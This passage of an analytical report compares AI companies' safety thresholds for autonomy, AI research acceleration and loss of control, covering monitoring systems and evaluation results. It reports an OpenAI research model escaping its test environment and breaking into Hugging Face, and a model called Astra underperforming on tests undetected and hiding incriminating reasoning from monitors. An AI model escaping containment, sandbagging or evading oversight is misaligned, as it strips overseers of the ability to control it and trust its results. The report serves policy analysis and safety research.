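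Running time may explain the difference. A model that keeps trying for longer can solve more capture-the-flag problems, even if it can't finish much harder software projects than before. Whatever the reason, someone who watched only METR's figure in late 2025 would have seen little sign of the change that led OpenAI to prepare for the High threshold.

The table compares when several thresholds would have fired for OpenAI's models with 7 August 2026, when OpenAI raised the alarm over Astra.

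| Threshold | When it fires for OpenAI | Compared with 7 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High in cybersecurity | February 2026 | About six months earlier |
| Completing AISI's 20-hour range at least once | Spring 2026, with GPT-5.5 | About three months earlier |
| METR horizon of 8 hours | June 2026 at the latest, with GPT-5.6 Sol | One to two months earlier |
| METR horizon of 40 hours, cheating runs discarded | June 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol | One to two months earlier |
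| METR horizon of 40 hours, cheating scored as failure | November 2026, with GPT-6 Astra | 15 weeks later |

A 40-hour threshold would have triggered late under METR's usual scoring rule, partly because METR was waiting for longer tasks. OpenAI could have run long tasks of its own sooner. An eight-hour threshold would have triggered before both the Hugging Face incident and the Critical alarm, but the High cyber threshold triggered even earlier.

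The AISI range is the best candidate for a useful warning between High and Critical. It measures sustained work in the relevant field, and GPT-5.5 completed it months before Astra's rating. A threshold based on the range would track both long-horizon autonomy and domain expertise. It would need updating because a model can now finish the range without being able to attack a defended network.

A forecast based on AISI's trend would have been less useful than the actual results. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute cyber tasks with 80% reliability. If that length doubled every 4.7 months, models would have reached eight hours in about August 2027. Mythos Preview completed tasks of that length more than a year earlier.

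In July, though, OpenAI mostly needed a different response, not an earlier warning. An eight-hour threshold would have helped if it had covered research prototypes and required monitoring whenever they used tools. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. For any model at least as capable as Sol, it now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, whether or not the work concerns cybersecurity. The rule depends on general capability relative to an earlier model, not on a Critical rating in any domain.

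## Anthropic's autonomy checkpoint and the AI research threshold

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included an autonomy checkpoint for models that could complete software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. When the company dropped the checkpoint, it kept a threshold based on how much AI speeds up AI research. It declared that threshold met in November 2026, days after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate.

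### From self-replication to hours of work

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", which is roughly what METR calls rogue replication. A model that reached it would automatically have needed stricter safeguards.

Anthropic replaced this threshold with the checkpoint a year later. It explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It had since concluded that replication abilities, at the levels it first considered, didn't call for ASL-3 protections.

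A model reached the checkpoint if it could "autonomously perform a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks". The hours were how long a human expert would need. Anthropic thought such tasks could be precursors to both self-replication and automated AI research.

Anthropic used the checkpoint mainly to decide when to start more demanding tests. If a model fell short of it, the company could conclude that the model was also below its AI research thresholds without testing for them directly. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would begin those tests and publish an update on its progress. The company also aimed to have ASL-3 security against theft in place, or nearly in place, by then, but none of this would have stopped a release.

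### When models reached the checkpoint

The definition didn't include a success rate, so it is hard to say when a model reached the checkpoint. METR measured a 50% time horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 later that year. If a 50% success rate was enough, Anthropic's models entered the range during 2025. But METR initially estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at just over an hour, so if the checkpoint required 80% success, Anthropic's newest model was still below the range when the company dropped the checkpoint in February 2026.

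By then the answer made little difference to security. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because of concerns about biological weapons, so a domain threshold had already triggered the main safeguard that the checkpoint was meant to trigger. The checkpoint was then useful only for deciding when to test for the AI research thresholds.

Anthropic didn't explain the removal in its change log or in its post announcing version 3.0. A likely reason is that a test for ruling models out stops being useful once the models pass it. Anthropic also complained more broadly in the post that fixed capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". But its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences, and the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint was a threshold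 of that kind.

### From replacing a researcher to doubling progress

Version 2.0 introduced the AI research threshold, and version 2.1 split it into two levels, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. Version 3.0 merged the two into one threshold, close to the higher level. Anthropic then revised the definition in April and July 2026.

| Version | Definition | What was to follow |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, AI R&D-4 | A model could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely | ASL-3 security, and a written case that risks from misaligned goals were acceptable |
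| 2.2, AI R&D-5 | A model could bring about "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute | ASL-4 security or stronger, and probably a written case |
| 3.0 | The ability to compress "two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year" | Work towards goals on a public roadmap |
| 3.4, by substitution | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost | Security research, records of AI development, alignment tests and published risk reports |
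| 3.4, by acceleration | Anthropic would "observe or expect double the rate of progress", plausibly because of AI | The same |

Before the merger, Anthropic had promised to make a written safety case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher. GovAI points out that it no longer promises one. A model that could do a junior researcher's job but hadn't doubled the pace of progress would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

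AI R&D-4 was about a model's ability, which Anthropic could in principle have tested by giving a model a junior researcher's work and checking the results. AI R&D-5 was about the effect on the pace of research. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024, multiplying 4.2-fold growth in computing power by a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a threefold gain from improvements made after training. Two years of such growth in one year would increase effective compute by a factor of 35 squared, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

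A company could have reached that figure just by buying far more chips. The current definition therefore requires that automating research plausibly account for much of the doubling. It also compares the pace with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without such help. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

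Under the July revision, AI that only offsets a slowdown in research progress doesn't meet the threshold. For example, if progress would have halved because the easy ideas had run out, but AI restored the old rate, AI would have doubled the pace from what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic reasons that the two forces might keep cancelling out, and it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The models in this example could still be very capable researchers, so they might be worth stealing or able to sabotage their successors without having crossed the threshold.

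### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic illustrates the first part of the calculation with a case in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of progress in one would be 81-fold growth. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

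Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this means for researchers. To find better algorithms, they need time to think and write code, but also computing power to run experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard way for economists to combine inputs, and gives the two equal weight:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

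If the computing power for experiments stays the same, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much research labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold increase. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the labour estimate to about tenfold after several months of faster progress. This matches the speed-up that METR had treated as a route to catastrophe when it assessed GPT-5.

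Cotra acknowledges that this estimate is very uncertain. If labour had a weight of 70% instead of 50%, for example, tripling the rate would take about five times the labour rather than nine. But the calculation shows that Anthropic set a high threshold. In Anthropic's simple case, with Cotra's equal weights, making researchers four times as productive would double algorithmic progress but raise the overall rate by only half. The way a company's researchers work could therefore change enormously while the company remained well below the threshold.

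### Tests and staff surveys

Anthropic had trouble showing that its models fell short even of the older threshold. LessWrong forum user wunan quotes a complaint that an Anthropic system card described all of the company's AI research tests as close to saturation, meaning the model had nearly reached the top score. Such tests can't measure how far a model is from replacing a researcher.

The company therefore relied partly on asking its staff. In the same system card, heavy users of the model reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x. Staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos. According to Cotra, by November 2026 staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about 12x with internal models.

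Those answers may exaggerate the effect. METR's randomised trial in 2025 found that developers thought AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it. The wording matters because "four times as productive" could mean writing four times as much code, or doing four days' worth of valuable research in one.

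Anthropic also relied on a staff survey for its February 2026 risk report. That month, it admitted that it was ruling the threshold out on more subjective grounds than it would like. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company also used internal test suites and monitored its own work for signs of acceleration, but published little of that evidence. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and thought the results were little evidence of the overall level of risk. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

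Records of what staff produced, like their opinions, are imperfect evidence of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to estimate what the increase would mean for research as a whole. All of them imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is a large one when AI writes much of the code.

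### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of progress more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

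The main measure in the public version was Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the rate at which Anthropic's models had gained points since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
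| Growth in the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. All of these estimates mainly concern tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that it is unclear how well they apply to messier work.

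Mowshowitz points out that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Including unreleased internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outsider who used only released models would therefore have had weaker and later evidence of the acceleration.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasons from the public version, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

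### Just under two, or roughly two

When a threshold is set at exactly a twofold speedup, a small difference in wording can matter a great deal. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

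METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. In November, Cotra, who also works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, concluded from its findings that the threshold "has already been crossed".

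METR's central figures don't quite support Cotra's conclusion. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. The policy compares the actual rate with this expected rate as well as with the historical one, and the actual rate is only about 1.7 times the expected one. If AI's share stayed at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to be double what Anthropic would expect without AI. That is still within the range METR considers plausible, so Cotra could be right.

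The threshold thus has much the same problem as a 40-hour horizon threshold, because in both cases the most important uncertainty is wide enough to put a company on either side of the line. Measuring a rate also takes longer, because the company needs several models spread over many months to see a change in the trend.

### How Anthropic declared the threshold met

Zinner traces how Anthropic's position on the threshold changed in the documents for its planned stock-market listing, which the company revised twice. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

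A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model was not close to replacing its research staff and, with less certainty, that it was below the threshold as a whole. Anthropic could still make the declaration because the policy covers acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has observed. Acting on a forecast is sensible when measurements arrive late, but Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means or how much it expects them to speed up progress.

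Even with the forecast, Anthropic made the declaration about 13 months after the date from which METR measures the faster progress. Some of the delay is excusable, since AI may not have been the main cause of that progress at first. If the threshold was met by mid-July, as METR thinks plausible, Anthropic was about four months late.

The discarded checkpoint might have given a much earlier warning. In late 2025, around when progress sped up, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks in the middle of the two-to-eight-hour range at a 50% success rate. But this is only one case, and OpenAI's o3 had reached the two-hour mark earlier in 2025 without comparable evidence that it accelerated research at OpenAI. The checkpoint also couldn't have measured how much faster Anthropic's research was going. It could have given the company a reason to start measuring the pace seriously, and perhaps to bring in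 METR before August 2026.

The consequences of meeting the threshold are less definite than under version 2.2. Anthropic plans to keep full records of its important AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to pursue ambitious security research and test its models' alignment systematically. It completed another planned measure, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, on 6 October, nearly three months ahead of target, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic tested that system on its filters for biological weapons, so one of the safeguards for the AI research threshold came from work on a domain threshold.

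Some of the policy's stricter promises apply only to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the AI research threshold. For example, an outside expert must review the full version of any risk report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. It isn't clear whether this duty applies yet, because Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming a model that crosses it. Another promise extends to models the company will "imminently develop". Under that promise, if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead of every competitor, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

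On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Anthropic's policy no longer requires a pause simply because safeguards aren't ready, so the pause went beyond the measures the company had listed for the threshold. But it leaves the main danger partly in place, since a model can speed up research inside the company without a general release.

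### A general danger measured in one field

The job described in AI R&D-4 would have required both technical expertise and the endurance to carry out long projects, although the threshold looks like a domain threshold because it concerns one kind of work. Neither of the two hypothetical models described at the start would clearly have met it, but the dependable office worker with ordinary knowledge would have come closer than the virologist that loses track after an hour.

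Anthropic's reasons for the threshold extend well beyond AI research. Its current policy also names energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where rapid automated research could be dangerous. The company tests only AI research because models are probably strongest there and their abilities are easier to assess. It also argues that faster AI research could make every other threat in the policy develop very quickly. AI research is therefore both a concern itself and an early sign of what may happen in other fields.

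The current measurement is also general. Anthropic judges whether progress has doubled by looking at its models' aggregate capabilities, including their scores across many benchmarks, none of which has to involve AI research. But the threshold doesn't measure long-horizon autonomy either, since a company could reach it by using AI to make many short tasks much faster.

METR's findings suggest that autonomy mattered more than expert judgement in this case. Models were still much worse than human experts at designing evaluations and choosing what to study, yet AI had apparently become the main reason for Anthropic's faster progress. The most likely explanation is that people supplied the judgement while models did long stretches of work with checkable results. That would favour using a horizon threshold as an early warning for AI research, and measuring the pace of progress directly to establish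 how serious the problem is.

Anthropic's policy has another threshold that comes closer to general autonomy. It covers AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets, that people rely on heavily, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The concern is that such a system could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The threshold depends on how people use the model as well as what it can do, and it isn't tied to a particular field or to a task length in hours. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic promises to report on the model's capabilities, propensities and the monitoring in place.

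The acceleration test depends more on the company than on the model. Anthropic has the staff, computing power and research methods to turn a capable model into faster progress. A developer with the same model but few chips for experiments might never see its rate of progress double, so it wouldn't cross a threshold worded like Anthropic's. If that developer's security were poor, a thief could take the model and use it somewhere with more computing power. A test of what the model can do would give the same result at both companies.

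## What became of the autonomy category at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both began with a threshold for autonomy and had dropped it by April 2025, while Anthropic was still using its two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. OpenAI made long-range autonomy a research topic. Google DeepMind turned to the narrower question of whether a model could deceive the people overseeing it. In May 2026, OpenAI began describing levels of general autonomy again, in a document written to meet new laws.

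### OpenAI's four levels of autonomy

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published its first framework, with four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and "model autonomy". OpenAI wanted the smallest set of tripwires that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably foresee. It included autonomy because an autonomous model could help people carry out large-scale misuse that adapts to attempts to stop it. A model would also need autonomy to acquire resources, improve itself or copy itself out of the company.

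| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single steps when told to | Release it |
| Medium | Chain varied actions and acquire resources, such as renting a server, or complete well-specified coding tasks in a small code base | Release it |
| High | Complete open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in production code that bring self-improvement significantly closer | Develop it further, but not release it |
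| Critical | Survive and replicate at a profit with minimal instruction, copy itself out past current security, or do AI research entirely alone | Neither |

These rules applied to a model's score with safeguards in place, so OpenAI could release a model with High abilities if the safeguards brought its score down to Medium. Refusals might lower the score enough in biology, but it is harder to see what would lower it for autonomy, because a model that refused open-ended programming work would lose much of its value.

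OpenAI called its levels speculative, and none of them included a task length. The Critical level also combined abilities that a model could have separately. A model might be able to run AI experiments on its own but not support itself on the internet, so staff couldn't have known from the rating alone which danger to prepare for.

In January 2025, o3-mini became the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for autonomy, less than three months before the company retired the category. A Medium rating did not restrict release, so the category apparently never delayed a release.

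### From tripwire to research topic

In April 2025, OpenAI split its model autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, alongside cybersecurity and the combined category of biology and chemistry. Long-range Autonomy became a research category, as did Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, which covers rogue replication that causes severe harm without the abilities OpenAI tracks elsewhere.

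OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria. The last column of the table below lists possible doubts about whether long-range autonomy meets each one.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Doubt about long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | The path usually runs through another field, such as cyberattack |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Task length measures difficulty rather than harm |
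| Severe | A plausible scenario that reaches OpenAI's bar for severe harm | Long campaigns of ordinary crime may fall short |
| Net new | An outcome nobody could achieve with the tools of 2021 | Little doubt, since no such agents existed |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or have no feasible way to remedy | People may have time to stop a long campaign |

OpenAI wrote that the threat models for the two demoted risks were "not yet sufficiently mature", which points mainly to the first two criteria, though it didn't discuss each criterion separately. It also described research categories in general as capabilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously, or that cause no direct harm but could weaken other safeguards. Long-range autonomy seems to fit both descriptions.

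The last criterion may matter more than OpenAI's explanation suggests. Sudden harms meet it more easily than slow ones, and a model that works for weeks at a time is likely to do its damage slowly. The model in the earlier example, which does office work dependably and runs a fraud through many copies, might not meet this criterion even if OpenAI had an excellent test for that capability.

A capability's status determines how much OpenAI has to do about it.

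| | Tracked category | Research category |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests before every release the framework covers | Work on developing tests |
| Thresholds | High and Critical | None |
| Safeguards | Must sufficiently minimise the risk before release at High, and during development at Critical | Possible responses only |
| Publication | Test results and the reasons for release, for major releases | Summaries of findings where feasible |

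For Long-range Autonomy, the possible response is a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour the developer didn't intend. OpenAI would require this report for any model that was also High or Critical in a tracked category. For Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, the only response OpenAI lists is to make it a tracked category, which leaves the safeguards themselves for later.

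The demotion has had less practical effect since February 2026, because the High cyber rating that OpenAI has applied since then already requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. In 2025, ChatGPT Agent was rated High only in biology and chemistry, where the required safeguards address misuse and theft. A working autonomy threshold could have added a misalignment report for it, although a 2025 agent probably could not have carried out a severe attack alone.

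OpenAI still needs to measure autonomy for another reason, whatever the category's formal status. One argument it accepts for the safety of a misaligned model is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, and someone has to test that claim before the company can rely on it.

### Google DeepMind's turn from replication to deception

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had an autonomy domain alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model reached the autonomy level if it could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain extra copies of itself on rented hardware. This is a form of rogue replication, a much narrower ability than finishing long tasks.

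The second version, from February 2025, had no autonomy domain. It added a part on "deceptive alignment", the risk that a system deliberately undermines human control. This part had two levels of instrumental reasoning, which means working out which steps would serve a goal, possibly including hiding something from an overseer. Both levels combine situational awareness, a model's ability to work out and use the details of its own deployment, with stealth, its ability to get around oversight.

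A model reaches the lower level when Google DeepMind can't rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. The company plans to respond by having software monitor the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the higher level when Google DeepMind can't rule this out even with that monitoring. In 2025 the company was still researching how to respond to the higher level.

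The AI research thresholds still partly covered autonomy. One described a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. In September 2025, the third version linked this danger to misalignment. Under that version, Google DeepMind would review a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before large-scale internal use of a model that had reached an AI research threshold. The version in force since April 2026 keeps thresholds for both AI research and misalignment.

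Stealth and endurance are different abilities, so these levels and a horizon threshold would classify many models differently. A model that works reliably for a week but can't hide its actions would cross a 40-hour threshold but reach neither instrumental reasoning level. METR's findings in early 2026 suggest that this combination is realistic, since agents could finish days of checkable software work but were much weaker at stealth.

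OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face incident arguably met Google DeepMind's description of the lower level, because it got out of its test environment while no software was monitoring its reasoning. Google DeepMind plans to use that kind of monitoring when a model reaches this level.

Astra may be near the higher level. OpenAI's safety overview reported that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning and thinks the problem may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also respected security restrictions better than Sol did. But Google DeepMind's levels depend on what a company can rule out, and it is much harder to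 rule things out by testing a model that can underperform undetected.

### Was autonomy too vague to track?

OpenAI's complaint about its old autonomy category was fair, because a threshold that covers online fraud, escape from the company and runaway research gives staff no clear scenario to prepare for. Separating these was an improvement. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety policies, called the new version clearly better in his 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He also welcomed its attention to misalignment inside the company, as the old version had a single sentence on alignment.

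Stein-Perlman still judged the new version "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". In the sections on safeguards, OpenAI mostly doesn't state how confident it must be that the safeguards work, so Stein-Perlman doesn't consider the framework much of a commitment. This criticism would apply even if autonomy had stayed a tracked category, because tracking it wouldn't specify how good the safeguards had to be.

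The break-in at Hugging Face later provided a concrete scenario. A defender of OpenAI's decision could argue that it was a cyberattack, which the cyber category covers, and that the damage was far below the threshold for severe harm. This argument is reasonable, since most frightening scenarios about autonomous models do involve a particular field. Its weakness is that OpenAI hadn't rated the research model in any field at the time.

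The difficulty of testing was a better reason for caution in April 2025. METR had published its time-horizon method only a month earlier, and OpenAI's rule requires a measure that closely tracks the potential for harm, which a result in hours doesn't do. METR's trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol more than a year later shows that the difficulty was real. The research categories partly answer Mowshowitz's objection about unlisted dangers, because they commit OpenAI to working on tests, but they set no deadline.

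The argument that autonomy has no safeguard of its own has held up least well over time. A developer can monitor what an agent does and restrict its access, even though it can't filter out long tasks the way it filters out questions about pathogens. OpenAI's 2025 framework already listed oversight and restricted permissions among the possible protections against a misaligned model.

OpenAI described a detailed version in August 2026. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small piece of text, and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a problem surfacing in this system. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

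An hour is short compared with the 29 hours Astra took to compromise a browser, so such monitoring could stop a long attack early. It would be too slow to prevent harm that takes one quick step, such as deleting a database. OpenAI also has automatic stops for customers. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action, but a task run through OpenAI's programming interface ends.

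### Can anyone measure AI self-improvement as OpenAI defines it?

OpenAI kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category because a rapid acceleration in AI could be hard to follow and impossible to reverse. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations", a description that fits biology much better than self-improvement.

| Level | Definition | What must follow |
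|---|---|---|
| High | The model's impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers in 2024 | Security controls against theft |
| Critical, leading indicator | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards |
| Critical, lagging indicator | An improvement as large as that from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | The same |

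Stein-Perlman was "moderately worried" about the framework's thresholds, and there is a good case that nobody can measure these levels as written. The High level compares today's researchers with themselves in 2024. Some researchers have joined since then, and those who were there can't easily estimate how much they would get done now with 2024 tools. METR's trial with software developers showed how wrong such estimates can be.

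According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's own figures show that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. If an agent's day is worth a third of a mid-career engineer's, each researcher has the equivalent of one such assistant and OpenAI has reached the High threshold, but if it is worth a tenth, OpenAI is well short. The threshold's definition doesn't include a rate for converting agent-workdays into engineer-workdays, or a rule for whether several weak assistants can count as a strong one.

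OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that none of the three models in that family reached High in self-improvement, and in September the company judged that Astra had not reached it either. That month OpenAI also said it had met its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The statements are compatible because an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, but outsiders cannot check how OpenAI distinguished between those two levels.

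The rating made little difference to the safeguards, however, because a High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls, which the High rating in cybersecurity already required. Self-improvement took over the most dangerous part of "model autonomy", so that part now requires no safeguards at High against the model's own behaviour.

Critical is the level with serious consequences, and its lagging indicator comes very late. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is one improvement in four weeks. If "several months" means three, the company would have made about three such improvements, or 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, before the indicator was met.

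A fivefold pace is also far above the doubling that Anthropic chose. In the simplified example used for Anthropic's threshold, if computing power grew only at its usual rate, making five years of overall progress in one year would take nine years' worth of algorithmic progress. With Cotra's equal weights for labour and computing power, that would require 81 times the research labour. These numbers are only illustrative, but a company could change drastically and still be below the fivefold threshold.

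The leading indicator should prevent such a delay, since OpenAI could act as soon as it had a superhuman research agent. But it would need a test for such an agent, and researchers are hard to rank. An agent might beat every human at speeding up training code and still choose poor research questions, which is roughly the pattern METR found on its judgement tasks. Anthropic had similar trouble defining a researcher's job, and it also ended up relying on the pace of progress.

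### Autonomy returns as loss of control

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set out how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. One of its four risk categories is loss of control, which covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The category's three tiers describe autonomy and deception together.

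| Tier | Ability to do long, complex work | Ability to avoid detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but falls short of experts | Deceives only in narrow tests with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Broadly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for extended periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

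These tiers come closer to a general autonomy threshold than anything in the 2025 framework. They cover work in any field. One example for the top tier, a model that gathers resources despite active countermeasures, resembles the old Critical level. But the tiers contain no task lengths or success rates. OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, and says they may change substantially.

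A model seems to need both abilities to reach Tier 2 or 3. The rule would therefore not apply to a model that can do an expert's work for weeks but can't hide what it is doing, or to one that deceives well but loses track of long tasks. This may be reasonable for loss of control, because people can usually stop a model they can see misbehaving. It offers less protection against misuse, where the person running the model wants it to continue.

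Astra's place in these tiers is debatable. It sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors, but Tier 2 requires reliable evasion. In Epoch's tests, models' work fell short of what Epoch expects from employees, which also counts against an expert rating. Astra does have a week-long horizon on checkable software tasks, so "complex, sustained tasks" is a fair description there.

The legal document sets a much lower bar for harm than the 2025 framework, covering a model that contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A long criminal campaign by an ordinary but dependable model could more plausibly meet this bar, if the campaign counted as one incident. OpenAI cannot deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it doesn't assign a specific safeguard to each loss-of-control tier. When it published the document, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework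 remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

Three months later, on 18 August, after the Hugging Face incident and the first alarm over Astra, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The revision is meant to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and to reflect the environments in which models operate. Constantin noted that most of the existing framework dated from December 2023.

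It is less clear who will do the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. The 2023 framework made that team responsible for testing for and forecasting catastrophic risks, and the research categories depend on someone continuing that work.

OpenAI has since published parts of a different approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI aspires to full safety cases of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, but was still working on a framework to codify the practice. The requirement would apply even to a model that scored low in every domain.

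On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped safeguards by stage. Researchers contain models in isolated environments, staff test alignment and closely monitor behaviour during internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment apply after release. This approach could cover long-horizon autonomy without a separate category. A developer would still need some measure of capability to decide how strong the containment must be, since a model that can work for a week has more behaviour to contain than one that stops after an hour.

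## OpenAI's long-running model: failures its evaluations did not catch

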